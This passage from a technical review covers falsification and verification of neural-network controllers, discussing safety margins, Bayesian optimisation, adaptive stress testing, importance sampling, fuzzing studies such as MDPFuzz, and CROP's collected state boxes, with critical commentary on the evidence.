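Proved envelopes exist for cars in a lane and for certain aircraft encounters, but most systems have none. For a lander that can tilt and spin, someone would first have to find a rule that is safe in every state that satisfies a suitable invariant.

Programs can do part of this work. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) computes reachable sets over a short time, uses them to construct an invariant and an envelope, and proves the result in the logic that VerSAILLE uses. If the equations are unknown, researchers can learn a model from data. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) constructs invariants for systems described by a ReLU network, and *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) handles systems in which a network supplies only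 the part of the motion that the known equations miss. Such a proof holds for the learned model, so any error in the model carries over to the guarantee.

Controllers that work from camera images are harder still. An envelope is defined in terms of positions and speeds, but the network receives pixels. It also has far more inputs than the controllers in the 2026 competition, which have at most 12. In theory, a generative model that produces an image for each state can link the states to the pixels, as Sydney Katz and her co-workers did for the taxiing aircraft. The proof then depends on two models, one of the motion and one of the camera images.

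## Can a search aim queries at the dangerous regions?

Engineers who have a simulator but no proved rule for safe behaviour can search for failures in simulation, then write verification queries about the states where the failures happened. Some searches have found failures with hundreds or thousands of times fewer runs than random testing. But how well a search works depends on the information that guides it, and in one comparison on LunarLander, guided searches did no better than random starts.

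### Measuring how close a run came to failure

A search needs a way to tell which of two safe runs came closer to failing. Engineers therefore give every run a safety margin, which is positive if the run was safe and zero or negative if it failed. For two aircraft at the same altitude, the margin could be the smallest distance between them during the encounter, minus 500 feet. Two of the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found had smallest distances of 498.5 and 309 feet, so their margins are −1.5 and −191 feet.

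Let w stand for everything the tester can vary, such as the start state and the gusts of wind, and φ(w) for the margin of the resulting run. Falsification then becomes an optimisation problem:

Find the w that makes φ(w) as small as possible.

The search succeeds as soon as it reaches a w with φ(w) ≤ 0.

Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, build margins for rules with several parts. If both parts of a rule must hold, they take the smaller of the two margins, and if one part is enough, they take the larger. In their example, a quadcopter with less than 30 percent battery has to stay below 3 metres. In other words, the battery must be at 30 percent or more, or the height must be below 3 metres. For battery level b and height h, the margin is

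φ = max(b − 0.3, 3 − h)

With a 20 percent battery and a height of 5 metres, this gives max(−0.1, −2) = −0.1, a violation. The margin is still −0.1 at 50 metres, so it doesn't direct the search toward the much more dangerous flight. Where the search looks also depends on the choice of units. If height were measured in hundreds of metres, the margins would be −0.02 at 5 metres and −0.1 at 50 metres, and the search would favour the higher flight.

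### Bayesian optimisation

Simulations can be slow, so Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that predicts the margin for every untested w. The prediction consists of an expected value m(w) and an uncertainty σ(w). The next run uses the w with the lowest value of

m(w) − √β · σ(w)

where β controls how strongly the search favours unfamiliar conditions. Suppose √β is 2. A start with an expected margin of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 1. A start with an expected margin of 5 and an uncertainty of 3 scores −1, so the search tries it first, although it looks safer on average.

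The model assumes that the margin changes smoothly, but taking the larger or smaller of two margins creates kinks. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate model to each part of the rule and combine the predictions. They tested this on a simple curve, the larger of a sine and a cosine. With separate models, the search reached the minimum in about 5 steps in all 15 attempts. With a single model, it took more than 35 steps and never reached the minimum in 5 attempts.

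Ghosh and colleagues then compared both versions of the search with random sampling on simulated controllers, giving each method 200 runs and repeating each comparison ten times. For a robot arm that has to reach a target, random sampling found no failures in three of the ten repetitions. For one controller on the mountain-car task, the search with separate models found far more failures than random sampling, but the search with a single model found fewer. They explain that the single model fitted the margin so badly that the tests chosen with it were worse than random ones.

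The ranking changes if severity matters more than the number of failures. The worst failure in each repetition had an average margin of −0.39 for the single model and only −0.04 for random sampling. Counting failures can also make a search look better than it is if it keeps returning to the same place, because twenty nearly identical crashes count as twenty failures.

Bayesian optimisation can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no failure exists if the lower limit on the margin is above zero for every w. But the guarantee requires a known limit on how irregular the margin can be, which engineers rarely have for a learned controller in a simulator. In the sine and cosine test, the true curve lay partly outside the single model's 95 percent band. The search settled on a point where the curve was positive, so an engineer who trusted that model could have declared a failing system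 safe.

### Looking for likely failures

The smallest margin may occur in a crash that requires an extremely unlikely series of gusts. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and co-workers developed for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for likely failures instead. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances one step at a time. The tester receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty if the run ends safely, and the penalty grows with the run's distance from failure. Each disturbance also reduces the total reward by the negative logarithm of its probability.

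Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so ten gusts with a probability of 0.1 each carry the same total penalty as five with a probability of 0.01 each. Among the series of disturbances that cause a crash, the most likely one gives the tester the highest reward. That makes the result useful for debugging, but it is a single failure and doesn't show how often the controller fails.

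### When a run only passes or fails

Sometimes the tester only learns whether a run failed. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied this case for a simulated car on a race track and a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, so collecting enough falls to learn where they happen would have taken far more runs than the 300,000 used to train it.

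Earlier versions of the controller fell much more often, and the training records showed where. Uesato and colleagues used these records to train a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability of failure from the start conditions. Their search draws many random starts, runs the controller only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until a run fails. These are the median numbers of runs needed to find a failure, across five controllers for each task:

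| Task | Random starts | Starts that failed during training | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race track | 1,000 | No failures found | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying old failures also helped, but a controller can learn to handle those starts and still fail from others.

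Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor relies on the final controller failing in situations similar to those where its earlier versions failed. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the records contain no examples of it.

### Correcting the failure rate with importance sampling

A search that concentrates on difficult starts sees more failures than the controller would have in normal operation. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. Let p(x) be the probability of start x in normal operation and q(x) its probability in the search. The estimated failure rate is

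P̂ = (1/n) · Σ W(xₜ) · cₜ, with W(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where cₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if the search has some chance of trying every possible start from which the controller can fail. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise choice makes q(x) proportional to p(x) times the square root of the true failure probability at x. Since nobody knows that probability, they use the predictor's estimate.

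Suppose that 1 percent of a lander's flights start in strong wind, and that it crashes in a tenth of those and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then 0.1 percent. In 1,000 ordinary runs, a tester should expect one crash and has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. If the tester instead starts half of the runs in strong wind, about 50 crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1 percent. Its typical error is 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for ordinary runs. Ordinary sampling would need 53 times as many runs to be as precise.

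Suppose the lander also crashes whenever it starts badly tilted, which happens in 0.2 percent of flights. The true crash rate is then 0.3 percent. If the predictor has never seen this problem, the search may choose a tilted start only once in 100,000 runs. In 99 percent of searches with 1,000 runs, no tilted start comes up, and the estimate stays near 0.1 percent with a misleadingly small estimated error. In the other 1 percent, a tilted start usually appears once, with a weight of 200, and the estimate jumps to about 20 percent. Almost every search is therefore badly wrong, even though the average over many searches is correct. By contrast, 1,000 ordinary runs have an 86 percent chance of including a tilted start.

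The method worked well in the experiments by Uesato and colleagues. To estimate the true rate within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 on the race track, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The gains are smaller than for finding one failure, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure. They argue that the predictor can't have missed much, because a neglected kind of failure would have made the estimates vary wildly. The tilted lander shows that a single search can fail to reveal this variation. But Uesato and colleagues could also check their estimates against the true rates from 5 million and 20 million ordinary runs. A tester who uses importance sampling to save runs wouldn't have that check.

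### When random testing does as well

Fuzzing, a method from software testing, keeps a pool of start states, makes small random changes to them, and keeps the changed versions that produce worse runs. In 2022, Pang and co-workers introduced MDPFuzz, which also keeps start states that lead to unfamiliar behaviour. They reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with this rule than without it, but they didn't compare either version with random testing.

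Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. On one task, for example, the pool stored the states in which runs ended instead of those in which they started. They rewrote the program and compared it with random testing and a simpler fuzzer without MDPFuzz's extra guidance on seven tasks, with 5,000 runs per method. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. The extra guidance didn't help on any task, and the simpler fuzzer found 175 percent more failures than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu and 33 percent more in a driving simulator.

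The exception was LunarLander, where all three methods found about the same number. The search had just two variables, because only the initial push varied. The controller failed from about 0.5 percent of starts, so 5,000 random runs should produce about 25 failures.

Mazouni and Gotlieb first suspected that the failures were spread evenly, which would give a search nothing to aim at. They ran the controller from 4 million evenly spaced starts and found clear clusters, including one in a corner of the range. The fuzzers should have been able to use these clusters but didn't. One possible reason is that a run with a lower score isn't necessarily closer to a crash, since LunarLander's score also depends on factors such as fuel use. Guided search usually beats random testing, but a tester can't assume it will on a new task without comparing the two.

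### Turning a failure into a query

A recorded failure concerns one run. To cover similar situations as well, an engineer can turn it into a verification query:

1. Take the state just before the failure and the action the controller chose there.
2. Put a state box around that state.
3. Make the action set contain only that action.
4. Ask a solver whether the controller chooses the action anywhere in the box.

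If the box contains the recorded state, the answer for the controller that just failed is already known to be SAT. The query becomes useful after retraining. A test on the recorded state can show that the retrained controller acts differently there, while an UNSAT answer shows that it never takes the old action anywhere in the box.

When a run ends in a crash, the box should surround the last state in which braking would still have worked. In the rescaled example of the falling lander, a craft with a speed of 0.6 has to start braking at a height of 0.36 or above. If it coasts past that point and crashes, no action could have helped in the last state before impact, so a box around that state is too late. An engineer can find the right state by going back through the recorded run and testing in the simulator whether a different action prevents the crash.

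In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues create a fixed-size box whenever a robot does something unsafe during training. They acknowledge that naming one action per box doesn't handle states where several actions are unsafe, so they also keep some hand-written queries.

Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea further in a method called CROP. When a robot collides, CROP takes the state one step earlier and gives each variable xᵢ the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ. For a distance sensor, this adds states in which the obstacle is slightly closer, where moving towards it is at least as dangerous. The same logic doesn't apply to other variables, such as the direction of the robot's destination.

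CROP also merges similar boxes that forbid the same action. It keeps two boxes apart if a sensor shows a nearby obstacle in one of them and its readings in the two boxes differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise, it replaces both with the smallest box that contains them. This keeps the list short but adds many states that the robot never visited. The robot has 23 state variables, so if merging doubles the width of every interval, the two original boxes together fill only one part in 4.2 million of the new one. An UNSAT answer for the merged box is still a proof, but a SAT answer may come from a state in which the action is harmless.

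Without merging, each box is tiny: with 23 variables, a box that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills 10⁻²³ of the state space. The hand-written queries for this robot cover far more because they don't constrain the destination's position. An engineer could widen the collected boxes in the same way, but would have to know which variables don't matter.

### The violation value

A SAT answer doesn't show how much of a box is affected. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a tool called ProVe that computes this share. For a box X and a forbidden action a, the violation value is

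(size of the part of X where f(x) = a) / (size of X)

The toy network from the first section chooses the forbidden action, a hard push, in 4.2 percent of the box. Calculating this share exactly takes too long to repeat throughout training, so Marchesini and colleagues estimate it by running the network on random states in the box. They then subtract the estimate from the controller's reward, which teaches the controller to avoid the forbidden action throughout the box rather than only in states where it has already crashed.

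CROP uses 10,000 random states. If the true share of states with the forbidden action is 0.3 percent, about 30 of the sampled states show it, and the typical error of the estimate is 0.05 percentage points. If none of them shows it, the true share could still be as high as 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence, so a sampled value of zero does not rule out the forbidden action as an UNSAT answer would. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that adds a probabilistic guarantee for the estimate.

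The CROP experiments compared four ways of training a robot to reach a destination without a map. After training, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli tested the controllers in surroundings they hadn't seen before. They also calculated exact violation values for five hand-written queries about moving towards a nearby obstacle:

| Training method | Average collisions in new surroundings | Average violation, trained with moving obstacles | Average violation, trained with fixed obstacles |
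|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from collected boxes (CROP) | 1.8 | 0.33% | 0.35% |
| Penalty from hand-written boxes | 84.9 | 0.37% | 0.38% |
| Penalty for collisions only | 2.4 | 0.43% | 0.52% |
| Fixed limit on collisions | 2.1 | 0.41% | 0.44% |

The controllers trained with hand-written boxes came second on the hand-written queries but had by far the most collisions in new surroundings. Good results on a fixed list of queries were therefore weak evidence that these controllers were safe elsewhere.

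The evidence for CROP itself is weaker. It averaged 1.8 collisions, compared with 2.4 for a simple collision penalty, which is a small difference given that results varied by 0.5 to 0.9 between training runs. It also did slightly worse than the hand-written boxes on the two queries about turning left and right. Marzari and colleagues convert one difference in violation values during training into 11,740 fewer collisions, but that figure counts sampled states inside boxes, not actual crashes.

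The study also did not test the last step of the recipe. The solver checked only the five hand-written queries, not the collected boxes, and CROP empties its list of boxes at the start of every episode. To build a lasting set of queries, an engineer would have to save the boxes and run the solver on them after training. Marzari and colleagues suggest in their 2026 survey that engineers can also use the maps of unsafe regions that enumeration methods produce to decide where to collect more training data.

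### Risk-guided searches from 2025 and 2026

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine a rough formal check with a search. Their method works as follows:

1. Group the states in recorded runs into clusters and draw a graph of how the controller moves between them.
2. Use Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models, to determine whether the controller is likely enough to reach its goal without entering an unsafe cluster.
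3. If Storm finds no problem, start new runs from the recorded states with the highest risk scores. A trained network supplies these scores.
4. If a state resembles the recorded data, change it in the direction where the controller's own reward predictions are least consistent.
5. Report a violation when the risk score exceeds a threshold.

Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulated diabetes patient whose blood sugar the controller must keep in a safe range with insulin. They ran the search even when Storm had already found violations. They compared it with DRLFuzz, a fuzzer that looks for risky states, and with a search that looks only for unfamiliar states. Each search had 100 runs.

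Storm found between 5 and 11 violations on each task. The new search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than Storm or DRLFuzz. On the insulin task, DRLFuzz found the most, with 100, but the new search's violations were more varied, with an average distance of 71.5 between them compared with 35.0 for DRLFuzz. In the navigation tasks, DRLFuzz's violations were about twice as varied as those of the new search.

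These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. In the published algorithm, a violation is a high score from the risk network, not a crash in the simulator. The search starts from states with high risk scores and checks the score before the simulator takes a step, so a violation on every task in the first run is unsurprising. The study also has no comparison with uniformly random starts, so it doesn't show how much the guidance adds.

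Le and colleagues also state a theorem that limits the probability of missing a violation to δ. It assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a cluster marked as risky, that the risk scores are nearly correct everywhere, and that the method recognises unfamiliar states with probability at least 1 − δ. These assumptions contain most of the conclusion, and the number of runs doesn't appear in the limit. Their test with a shield that replaces risky actions is more useful. With the shield on, Storm found no violations in the navigation tasks, but the search still reported 63 and 57. If even a few of those were real, a clean result from the graph alone would have been misleading.

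Prashant and Easwaran use targeted states to improve a controller instead of testing a finished one. They retrain it from starting states that lead into the gap between their cautious and generous safe regions. They find these states with a generative model that turns points in the gap, and their close neighbours, back into states.

They compared this with six other ways of continuing the training. All of them began with the same 100,000 episodes of ordinary training and added another 100,000. The table shows the lower and upper limits on the probability of a violation for four of the seven methods:

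| Second half of training | Four-legged robot | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|
| More ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| CoDE, which generates training environments | 8–29% | 15–29% |
| Adversarial curriculum | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Generated scenarios | 9–18% | 10–15% |

More ordinary training barely changed the upper limits from the first half (41 percent for the robot and 48 percent for pole balancing), while targeted training cut them by more than half. But the adversarial curriculum, an older method that deliberately makes training harder, did almost as well. Even the best upper limits, 18 and 15 percent, are far too high for a safety-critical system. The gap between the two regions would also be a sensible place to draw state boxes for verification queries, but Prashant and Easwaran didn't try this.

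### Combining targeted and random queries

A search only finds failures that its margin measures. If a lander's margin depends on impact speed, nothing steers the search toward gentle landings in the wrong place. The search also tends to stay near failures it has already found, or near states that a model predicts are risky. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists rare failures over long runs among the field's open problems.

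A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't show that a controller is safe. It doesn't even put a statistical limit on the failure rate, as random runs without a failure do, because its runs don't represent normal operation and each one is chosen using earlier results.

A simple safeguard is to use some of the runs for random samples. In the lander example, suppose half of the 1,000 runs follow normal operation and the other half follow the predictor. The chance of including a tilted start rises from 1 to 63 percent. Every start is at least half as likely as in normal operation, so no weight can exceed 2 and a single crash can't push the estimate to 20 percent. If wind were the only danger, the mixture would still be 26 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, about half the gain of the fully targeted search.

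The same reasoning applies to verification queries. If a danger requires three variables to be in an extreme tenth of their range, and the fixed action set contains the dangerous action, 500 random boxes have a 97 percent chance of meeting it. If the engineer replaces half of them with targeted boxes, the remaining 250 still have an 82 percent chance. If all 250 return UNSAT, the upper limit on the share of random queries that return SAT is 1.2 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if all 500 had been random and returned UNSAT. The targeted boxes can't count towards this limit, but they can examine places that random boxes almost never reach.

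No published experiment seems to compare mixed, purely targeted and purely random verification queries. Uesato and colleagues propose a similar combination for whole runs. They would run random testing and the failure predictor side by side, then use the random estimate if random testing finds several failures and the predictor's estimate otherwise. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone. They present it as a worst-case argument, not an experiment. Their rule could discard the one random failure that the predictor had missed, whereas a weighted mixture would keep it.

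The closest evidence comes from the failures that Mazouni and Gotlieb collected. On ACAS Xu, random testing and the two fuzzers seemed to find different kinds of failures. In the driving simulator and a task with several cooperating robots, random testing found a wide spread of failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on clusters that random testing had covered less well. We would expect these patterns if the two approaches complement each other, but they are only suggestive because they come from two-dimensional pictures of data with up to 406 dimensions.
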